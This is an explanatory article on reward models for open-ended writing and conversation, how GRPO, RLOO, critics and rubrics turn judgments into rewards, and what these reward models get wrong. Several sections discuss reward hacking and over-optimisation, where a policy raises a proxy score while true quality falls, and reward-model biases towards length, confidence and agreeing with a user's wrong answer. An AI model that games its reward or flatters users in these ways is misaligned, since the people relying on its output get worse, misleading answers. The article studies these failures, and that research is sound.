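# Reward models for language tasks without checkable answers, and how their errors interact with mode-seeking reinforcement learning

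## Reinforcement learning when no program can check the answer

During reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to follow instructions from worked examples. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the situation, the whole answer as the action, and the reward as a measure of how good that answer is for that prompt.

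When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a few lines of code can compute the reward. In the usual form, given in *Writing-Zero* (2025), the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. For computer programs, unit tests can provide the reward. These are called verifiable rewards, and *StoryAlign* (2026) credits them with much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming.

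A non-verifiable task has many acceptable answers, and no program can decide which of them are good. Writing a short story is one example, since a program has no correct story to compare it against. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote rhymed couplets about a fish with a hopeful view of its bowl, and the other based its poem on the old joke about a three-second memory. Neither poem is wrong, and many others would also have been acceptable, whereas a question about who is president has one right answer. Giving advice and holding a conversation are also mostly non-verifiable tasks.

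Human readers also disagree about which stories are better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and any two of them chose the same story between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.548. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators hardly agreed at all. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a similar scale, was between −0.003 and 0.074 for their overall preferences, depending on which models had written the stories, and all seven agreed on only three pairs. Agreement may have been higher in *Rubric Curriculum RL* because it compared a trained model with the same model before training, so the better story may often have been obvious. Story quality is always relative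 to some group of readers, but training needs a single number for it. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to supply that number, usually from records of which of two answers people preferred.

### One step of training

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper. The training program samples four stories from the policy, and the reward model scores them 9, 3, 3 and 1, for an average of 4. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the story that scored above average more probable and the other three less probable. It does this for a batch of prompts at once, then samples new stories from the updated policy and repeats the process. A kind of story that scored well in one batch therefore appears more often in later batches and earns more reward.

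The mathematics behind the step is short. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that all these methods try to increase, the expected reward J = E[R], an average over the answers the policy would give. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, but a standard identity turns the gradient of J into something that a program can estimate from samples:

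∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. For each sampled answer, the program finds the change of weights that would make the answer more probable and scales that change by the reward. On its own, this would raise the probability of even the story that scored 1, though by less than the others. Subtracting a baseline from every reward fixes this. The subtraction doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities must sum to one and so cannot all rise together, and a good baseline also makes the gradient estimate less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an answer scored than is typical for its prompt.

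Algorithms differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization, for years the standard choice, trains an additional network to predict it, often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and uses the other answers to the same prompt. For a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of answer i is

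Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. For the four stories the standard deviation is 3, and the advantages are about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The original experiments used 64 answers per question. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits how far a single batch can move the probability of any word.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is closely related to GRPO. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to training language models on human preferences. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the *other* answers from each answer's reward and does not divide the result by anything. The story that scored 9 has a baseline of 2.33, so its advantage is 6.67. For a group of n answers, this advantage equals the reward's difference from the group mean multiplied by n/(n − 1), so the main difference in how the two methods calculate the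 advantage is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) also describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify the errors of an imperfect reward model. Three answers scored 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 receive exactly the same advantages as three answers scored 1, 4 and 7. If differences as small as a tenth of a point are mostly noise, GRPO still weights them as heavily as it weights the larger differences.

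A single large error also affects the other stories in its group. Suppose the story that scored 9 deserved only a 3. The correct scores would be 3, 3, 3 and 1, with an average of 2.5, so the algorithm would make the other two stories that scored 3 more probable. The mistaken 9 raises the average to 4, so the algorithm makes them less probable instead.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

Most training of this kind adds a restraint. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model, the objective becomes

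maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over answers sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models are identical. If the policy gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model did, the penalty for that answer is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, but the effect of that value depends on the scale of the rewards. RLOO normally subtracts the penalty from each answer's reward before computing advantages, while GRPO adds it to the training loss as a separate term.

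The penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from the earlier model and exploit weaknesses in the reward instead of improving. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial because optimising a reward model without it makes the text less coherent. According to Lambert, many developers who train on verifiable rewards have stopped using the penalty, while most training on human preferences still used it in 2026. Checking an answer against a known result leaves a policy fewer errors to exploit than scoring a story with a learned model does.

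The objective has an exact solution, a reweighted version of the reference model in which high-scoring answers gain probability. How sharply they gain it matters because good answers to an open-ended prompt tend to come in clusters. Stories about a lighthouse, for example, might include a cluster of ghost stories and a cluster of stories that end in a rescue at sea. A mode is a region of similar answers with high probability or high reward. Training is mode-seeking if it ends with most of the probability on one mode or a few, whatever the cause, as when a policy that used to write both kinds of lighthouse story now writes almost only rescues.

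### When the score and the quality part ways

The proxy score is the number the reward model outputs, and true quality is what that number is supposed to measure. Training optimizes only the proxy score, and measuring true quality takes a lot of work because people have to judge it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while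 true quality stalls or falls. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation more narrowly, as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly means less true reward. This would exclude a run whose quality merely levels off. The wider definition is more useful for open-ended tasks, because a developer who watches only the proxy score cannot tell a plateau in quality from progress. Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. As Lambert stresses, an over-optimised policy gets better at raising the reward model's score even on new prompts, but that score is an imperfect measure of quality.

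The KL penalty did little about this in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Raising β made the policy stop moving away from the starting model sooner, but at any given distance from that model the gold score was no better than without a penalty. They compare the effect to ending training early and warn that the result could depend heavily on their settings.

Reward hacking, as the term is commonly used, means behaviour that earns a high proxy score by exploiting an error in the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal footing by asking when it is possible at all. Let J(π) be the average proxy score of a policy π and J*(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

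J(π) < J(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

With some proxies, a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For example, a robot might be asked to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no set of clean rooms scores higher than a set the owner would prefer.

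That exception does not apply to policies that can act at random, as a language model does when it samples an answer. Skalse and colleagues prove, for environments with finitely many states and actions, that a proxy is unhackable over all such policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A reward model can therefore rank every individual answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three stories have true rewards of 1, 3 and 4, and a reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4. A policy that always writes the middle story has a true average of 3 and a proxy average of 2. A policy that picks the worst or the best story with equal probability averages 2.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy average but lowers the true one.

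In practice, then, almost any learned reward is hackable, so the definition is a weak guide to danger. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The three stories are an example, because continued training would arrive at the best story, which also has the highest proxy reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the condition for an unhackable proxy is clearly too restrictive. It argues that a usable definition should first require that the proxy was reasonable to begin with, and then set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

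The example with three stories also shows that more variety can be harmful. The harmful change there made the policy more varied, and concentrating on the top-scoring story would have been best. Concentration does harm when the reward model gives the top score to the wrong answer. In that case, a diversity-preserving objective, one whose best solution keeps probability on several good answers, would make the policy produce the wrong answer less often, provided that the other high-scoring answers do not owe their scores to the same mistake.

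## How a reward model scores open-ended text

The way a reward model scores answers partly determines whether several of them score high because of the same mistake. Reward models for stories, advice and conversation are mostly language models retrained or prompted to judge answers. They differ in what they learn from and what they output, which may be a number for one story, a choice between two, or a count of the criteria a story meets.

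### Scores learned from pairs

Annotators comparing two answers to a prompt sometimes mark their preference on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost every developer then reduces the mark to a chosen answer and a rejected one. Meta used the strength of each preference as an extra term when it trained the reward model for Llama 2, but Lambert writes in his textbook that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

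The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and assumes that an annotator chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the annotator is as likely to choose one answer as the other. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen, and a lead of three points gives it a probability of 0.95.

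Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. They then train it to make the recorded choices probable. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Suppose the model scores a ghost story 2 and a rescue story 1. If the annotator chose the ghost story, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the annotator chose the rescue story, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about 2.7 times as large. Most developers train on the pairs only once, because the model tends to overfit on further passes.

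The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. The added amount could differ from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt. A 7 for a lighthouse story and a 5 for a goldfish poem therefore don't show that the story is better. A single score also isn't the probability that an answer is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a developer who needs such a probability has to fit a separate calibration step. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect GRPO or RLOO, because both subtract an average over answers to the same prompt.

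The size of a point is also a convention. In the formula above, each extra point of lead multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives that formula from a more general model in which random noise disturbs each comparison, and shows that Bradley-Terry is the case where the scale of the noise equals 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the equivalent observation that multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same constant leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The spread of the scores therefore depends on how consistent the annotators were as well as how much the stories differ. The fitted gap between two stories is three points if careful annotators choose the better one 95% of the time, but only one point if hurried annotators choose it 73% of the time.

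The scale of the scores matters for the KL penalty because developers choose the penalty's coefficient, β, relative to that scale. Doubling every score while keeping β fixed has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. A β that kept a policy close to the reference model under one reward model may therefore let it move much further under another. GRPO avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so β is always applied relative to scores with a standard deviation of 1.

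A single score also can't capture everything people mean by "better". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several limits. Each comparison must have a winner, even between two equally good poems. The score combines all qualities, so a vivid but muddled story may score the same as a clear but dull one. The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, but people's sometimes aren't. If a reader prefers story A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those choices. A program that checks a sum avoids these problems because its 1 means "correct" on every prompt.

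Fitting the scores is harder for fiction than for most other tasks. *Writing-Zero* tested whether the scores of a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, matched recorded preferences between pairs of texts. They matched on 94.3% of pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety questions, but on only 56.4% of pairs of creative writing in Chinese, where guessing would give 50%. Language can't explain much of that drop, because the model reached 90.8% on a Chinese version of RewardBench. *Writing-Zero* also trained a scalar model on 200,000 in-house comparisons, which reached 64.7% on the creative writing. No model could come near 100% because readers disagree about stories.

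### Critics that explain before they score

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, often after discussing the answers. In the simplest version, a developer prompts an existing language model with the question, two answers and instructions for judging. MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, prompts the model to give a short explanation and then choose "A", "B" or a tie. Lambert notes that generative models tend to score lower than scalar ones on tests of reward models. *Writing-Zero* found the same for writing, but training with a generative model still produced a better policy.

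*Writing-Zero*, a paper from Alibaba, builds its critic from Qwen3-32B-Base, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Given a prompt and two answers, the critic first writes criteria suited to the prompt, then critiques the answers and scores each from 0 to 10.

The team started with 30,000 writing comparisons and kept about 10,000 in which a scalar reward model scored the chosen answer highly and well above the rejected one, so the critic learned mostly from pairs that a scalar model could already separate clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sample critiques for 1,000 of these pairs. It gave the higher score to whichever answer came first about 60% of the time, so the team presented every pair in both orders and kept the 500 pairs where both verdicts matched the recorded choice.

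After fine-tuning on those critiques, the critic was trained with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for scoring the chosen answer at least two points higher than the other, partial credit for a smaller lead, and −1 for scoring it lower. This makes the reward verifiable, because the critic's scores can be checked against the recorded choice.

The critic compares answers, but training the policy requires a reward for each one. Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the algorithm that *Writing-Zero* introduced, gets from one to the other as follows:

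1. The program samples a group of stories for a prompt and picks one at random as a temporary reference.
2. The critic compares each story in the group with that reference story.
3. A story that scores higher than the reference gets an advantage of 1, and any other story gets −1. The algorithm doesn't subtract a mean or divide by a standard deviation, because wins and losses roughly balance over many random choices of reference.
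4. If the verdicts are too lopsided, the program drops the prompt from the batch. With 16 stories, it keeps a group only if at least four fall on each side.

Suppose the critic's scores for the four lighthouse stories were again 9, 3, 3 and 1, and one of the stories with a 3 became the reference. The top story would get 1 and the rest −1. The top story would also get 1 if it had scored only 4, so a wildly inflated score can't dominate the group as it can in GRPO, but a slightly better story gets the same reward as a far better one. If the program picked the top story as the reference, every story would get −1 and the group would drop out.

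On fixed pairs, the critic agreed with the recorded choice for 57.5% of the creative writing, well below the scalar model's 64.7%. It had seen far less data, and the team stopped its training early because more than 95% of the sampled prompts had become useless for learning. A calculation in *Rubric Curriculum RL* shows why such a weak judge can still help. Draw two stories from the policy and keep the one that the judge rates higher. If Δ is the difference in their true quality and q is the probability that the judge picks the better story, the expected gain over a single draw is

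gain = E[ |Δ| · (q − ½) ]

If two stories typically differ by 20 points out of 100, and the judge is right 57.5% of the time regardless of the difference, its choices gain an average of 1.5 points over choosing at random. The paper proves that a small, idealised step of reinforcement learning on the judge's win rates moves quality in the same direction as this average gain. The formula for the gain gives most weight to pairs that differ greatly, and it applies to the stories the policy currently writes. Accuracy on an old set of pairs doesn't account for the size of the differences or cover the current stories, so it's a poor guide to how well a judge will train a policy. The gain disappears if the policy's stories no longer differ in quality.

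On the *Writing-Zero* team's own test, Qwen3-32B-Base's score rose from 1.23 to 3.84 after training with the critic and to 2.83 after training with the scalar model and GRPO. The team scored the test with another scalar reward model, which they had fitted to preferences on the same test and found to agree well with people. On the public benchmark WritingBench, the scalar-trained policy scored higher than the critic-trained one (8.87 against 8.29), although it had begun to produce gibberish.

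People judged a second pair of policies, which both started from a model the company had already trained on worked examples. On 166 prompts, they rated the critic-trained policy better than its starting point 47 times, worse 13 times and about the same 106 times. They rated it better than the policy trained with the scalar model 28 times, worse 18 times and about the same 120 times. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 nearly one time in five. The two policies also differed in both reward model and algorithm, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

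In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to judge a narrower task, continuing a story from character profiles, an outline and the plot so far. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations but gave no reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro supply the reasoning. They kept about 1,400 cases in which it made the same choice as the screenwriters whichever continuation came first. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic on the other pairs, along with extra pairs on which several commercial models agreed. However, an appendix describes the preference data as machine annotations, so it is unclear how much of the training data came from the screenwriters.

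On 500 test pairs labelled by screenwriters, the critic agreed with the experts 68.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0%, and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size as the critic 54.1%. *Writing-Zero* found the opposite, and the amount of data may explain the difference. Its scalar model learned from 200,000 comparisons, probably many more than the one in *Rewarding Creativity*. A critic may need fewer comparisons because it has already learned how to discuss stories from ordinary text.

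Li and colleagues then used the critic to train a 72-billion-parameter policy, turning comparisons into rewards with the same random-reference method as *Writing-Zero*. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained policy's stories to those of its starting point 72.4% of the time and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time, with Gemini winning 25.4% and the rest tied. The researchers also trained a version with the Bradley-Terry model as its reward, and the critic's version won 62.7% of comparisons with it. Because only the reward differed, this comparison is better evidence for generative critics than anything in *Writing-Zero*.

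A critic samples its text, so its verdict can change between runs or with the order of the answers, whereas a program that checks answers returns the same result every time. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the *Writing-Zero* critic's accuracy on creative writing from 57.5% to 59.2%, but took eight times the compute. Comparisons also have no fixed standard. If every story in a group is bad, BRPO still rewards the ones that beat the reference, whereas if every solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, a checker gives them all −1 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

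### Lists of criteria

A rubric reward scores a response against written criteria, which a language model checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the form that later work builds on. For each prompt, a strong language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. One of the paper's medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its criteria include applying the correct formula, recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and explaining why the doctor should correct only part of the imbalance at first.

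The model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

A rubric for the lighthouse story might require that the keeper's decision changes the outcome (essential), that the storm affects the plot (important), that the dialogue suits the period (optional) and that the story avoids explaining its own moral (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A story that fails only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, which is higher than the 1.7/2.9, or 0.59, for a story that meets it but states its moral and has dialogue that doesn't suit the period. "Essential" therefore only means a large weight, and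 a story can make up for failing that criterion by meeting others. In an alternative version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which worked best overall in the experiments.

A verifiable reward is equivalent to a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. In a rubric for open-ended text, a language model judges each criterion and can be wrong, and the criteria may not cover everything that matters. Rubrics can be useful even where a program can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes using them to penalise spurious reasoning in mathematical solutions that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

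Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science, but did not test writing. They evaluated some of the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. A policy trained with a judge that gave marks from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer. Training with model-written rubrics gave 32.0% if the rubrics were written without a reference answer and 35.9% if they were based on one. A lighthouse story has no reference answer, so a developer applying the method to fiction would have to start from the lower-scoring kind of rubric. GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and marked the test, which may have inflated all of these scores. The importance labels seem to matter little, since in a separate test rubrics without them scored 38.8% and the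 full version scored 37.2%.

*Rubric Curriculum RL*, by researchers at Oxford and Microsoft, uses rubrics to score fiction, with no reference answers, human labels or stronger judge. The judge is a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, the model the policy starts from. It compares two stories at a time on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The policy writes eight stories per prompt, and each story's reward on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

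Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, because the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps in trials with a single criterion. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with three criteria the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼. A story that beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion, three on one older criterion and five on the other gets a reward of 0.71. If the judge compares each pair once, eight stories need 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 per prompt with all 13 criteria. A program checking answers would run eight times per prompt.

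The paper's three annotators preferred the trained model to its starting point 70.5% of the time. The comparison with ordinary rubrics relies on language models as judges. On a benchmark called FictionBench, GPT-5.2 compared four versions with the starting model:

| How the judge scores a story | Win rate, all criteria from the start | Win rate, criteria added one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Marks each story separately | 57.5% | 55.7% |
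| Compares stories in pairs | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories instead of scoring them separately. But on HealthBench, separate scores worked nearly as well as comparisons when the criteria were introduced one at a time, with an improvement of 13.4% against 14.6% for comparisons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* attributes the difference to the criteria. Whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment is close to a matter of fact. Judging whether a story has a clear plot is much more subjective, and it is easier to say which of two plots is clearer. Even a strong judge can prefer one set of stories when comparing and another when scoring. On another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the trained model's stories over the starting model's 59.2% of the time, but gave them slightly lower scores on average, 40.0 against 40.8.

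### Combining a writing score with a constraint check

Many writing prompts include requirements that can be checked, such as a word limit or a compulsory opening sentence, but a score for writing quality can miss violations of them. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has no more than 15 words. A slogan that broke these rules scored 9.0, slightly higher than the 8.9 given to one that followed them.

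One method combines two models. A Bradley-Terry model, built on Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and trained on 200,000 human comparisons, scores the writing. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists the constraints in the prompt and checks each one. An answer passes only if it meets them all, because the method's designers consider writing that breaks one constraint no more usable than writing that breaks several.

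The simplest way to combine the two results is to average them, but then a well-written answer that breaks the rules can still finish above its group's average and become more probable. RLMR subtracts a penalty δ from every answer that fails the check, and sets it just high enough to put all of them below the average. Suppose k of the n answers fail, the best of those scored r_v, and the researchers want it to end up at least γ below the new average. The smallest penalty that achieves this is

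δ = (n · r_v + n · γ − Σ rᵢ) / (n − k)

If three answers have scores that add up to 19, one of which scored 8 but broke a constraint, and γ is 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. That answer's score falls from 8 to 4 and the average falls from 6.33 to 5, which leaves the answer exactly one point below the new average. The lower average also helps the answers that passed. One that scored 6, for example, moves from below average to above it. If every answer in a group breaks a constraint, no penalty can separate them, and the program discards the group.

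Liao and colleagues trained four models on 8,739 prompts, and the table shows their results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the WritingBench answers. The WriteEval figure is the share of answers that Claude Opus 4 judged better than a reference answer, which human experts had picked from the answers of six strong models. In IFEval, a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions.

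| Reward used in training | WritingBench | WriteEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 80.41% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 82.77% |
| Plain average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 86.65% |

Training on the writing score alone made the model worse at following instructions, while training on the check alone made it write worse. The check alone didn't improve IFEval either, though it raised the score on ComplexBench, another test of following instructions, from 74.78% to 83.94%. A policy can evidently get better at passing a language model's checks without getting better at passing a program's, so the constraint half of the reward only approximates a verifiable one.

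The human evidence is more limited. On 200 prompts, with ties allowed, annotators preferred RLMR to the policy trained on the writing score alone 45.5% of the time and to the policy trained on the plain average 33.5% of the time. The paper's abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which matches neither figure. RLMR also corrects only for broken constraints, so the Bradley-Terry score alone still determines the ranking of answers that pass the check.

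## What reward models get wrong

A learned score can be wrong about a single story or about a whole class of stories, and the two kinds of error have different remedies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between an answer's true quality and its proxy score the proxy gap. Random noise, systematic bias and unfamiliar text can all cause this gap.

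Suppose several lighthouse stories all deserve a 5. Noise moves their scores up or down at random, so one gets 5.4 and the next 4.7. Bias shifts the scores of all stories with some feature in the same direction, for example by adding half a point for each extra page. Unfamiliar text forces the reward model to extrapolate. If its training comparisons never included a story told as a ship's log, it might give such a story a 2 or a 9.

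Averaging reduces noise, whether over more training comparisons or over many different stories, some of which get too much reward and others too little. It doesn't reduce bias, because a reward model that favours length will give extra reward to every long story. Developers have to identify the favoured feature and correct the reward or the data. For unfamiliar text, they can keep the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, or collect new comparisons. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation instead pushes the policy towards text that the training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score.

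Most of the *Writing-Zero* critic's errors on creative writing seem to recur when it repeats a judgment. Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised its accuracy by less than two points. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen by about eight points.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a reward model is biased. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore tested for length bias with school mathematics problems, where they could change an answer's length without changing whether it was correct. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477. An unbiased reward model should score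 the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

None of the five reward models they tested did so. The oldest, a DeBERTa model from the OpenAssistant project, did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models became more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

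On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the rank correlation between score and answer length was 0.611 for the DeBERTa model and 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led that benchmark at the time. These figures pool answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO and RLOO only compare answers to the same prompt. In a sample of 64 answers to each of several hundred general instructions, the average absolute correlation within a prompt was only 0.10 across the five models.

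*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured bias by splitting the pairs in the original RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or less of a given feature than the worse one. The table shows how often three reward models chose the better answer in each group.

| Reward model | Length: more / less | Paragraph breaks: more / fewer | Exclamation marks: more / fewer |
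|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 89.9% / 89.3% | 92.8% / 90.7% | 94.3% / 85.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 95.1% / 77.9% | 93.2% / 75.6% | 90.8% / 71.1% |
| INF-ORM (70 billion) | 96.7% / 95.7% | 97.8% / 93.9% | 97.9% / 90.7% |

The largest model appears almost free of length bias here, but on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, INF-ORM and GRM were both much less accurate when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. INF-ORM was right on 92.8% of pairs when the better answer was the more elaborate one and 52.4% when the worse answer was, where guessing would give 50%. GRM fell from 86.7% to 45.7%. In one example from Shinoda and colleagues, FsfairX scored two explanations of why leaves change colour, and it rated a long one with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, accurate one.

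For advice and conversation, a bias towards confidence or agreement may matter more than one towards formatting. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included it. In another test, the researchers took questions that the reward models had judged correctly and added a wrong answer to the user's message. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A simple correction to the reward model's internal state reduced the length and hedging biases, but it didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with the user.

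They also found that scores depend on which language model's writing an answer resembles. For each of 4,800 chat answers, they calculated how much more probable it was under each of ten language models than under the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. A policy could therefore gain or lose reward by drifting towards another model's phrasing. This was one of the paper's few tests on open-ended prompts, since most of the others needed questions with known answers.

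### Agreement with readers of fiction

Each of the 1,133 items in the *StoryAlign* benchmark has a prompt and four stories, one of which is marked as the best. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o prompted as a judge, was right 66.3% of the time. Eight scalar reward models scored between 14.9% and 49.7%, with three clearly below 25%. Random errors alone would not push accuracy below 25%, so those three must have favoured something that the best stories tended to lack.

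The marked stories are only partly a record of what readers prefer:

- For 509 items, the best story is one that a person posted to an online writing forum, and the other three are by language models. The researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped 91 further items where the annotators were unsure.
- For 394 items, all four stories are by language models. Four other language models ranked them and largely agreed, and annotators then checked the ranking, which stood if they couldn't decide.
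- For 230 items, also with four machine-written stories, the language models disagreed too much, so people ranked the stories themselves.

The annotators were English students with bachelor's degrees. People ranked the stories from scratch in only a fifth of the benchmark, and a model can do well on another third by agreeing with other language models. One method that prompts a language model to score stories picked the marked story in 94% of the items where every story was machine-written, but in only 54% of the items that included a human story. Existing reward models also did worse on these items, which suggests a bias towards machine-written fiction.

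*StoryAlign* trained its own reward model on about 100,000 pairs, and the better of two versions reached 75.0%. An early attempt used human stories as the chosen answers and machine stories as the rejected ones, and scored below 30%. *StoryAlign* suggests that this model had learned to tell human from machine prose by superficial cues, without learning what makes a story good. The final version may still rely on such a cue, since the stories it picks mix very short and very long sentences more than the marked stories do, and human writing also tends to mix them.

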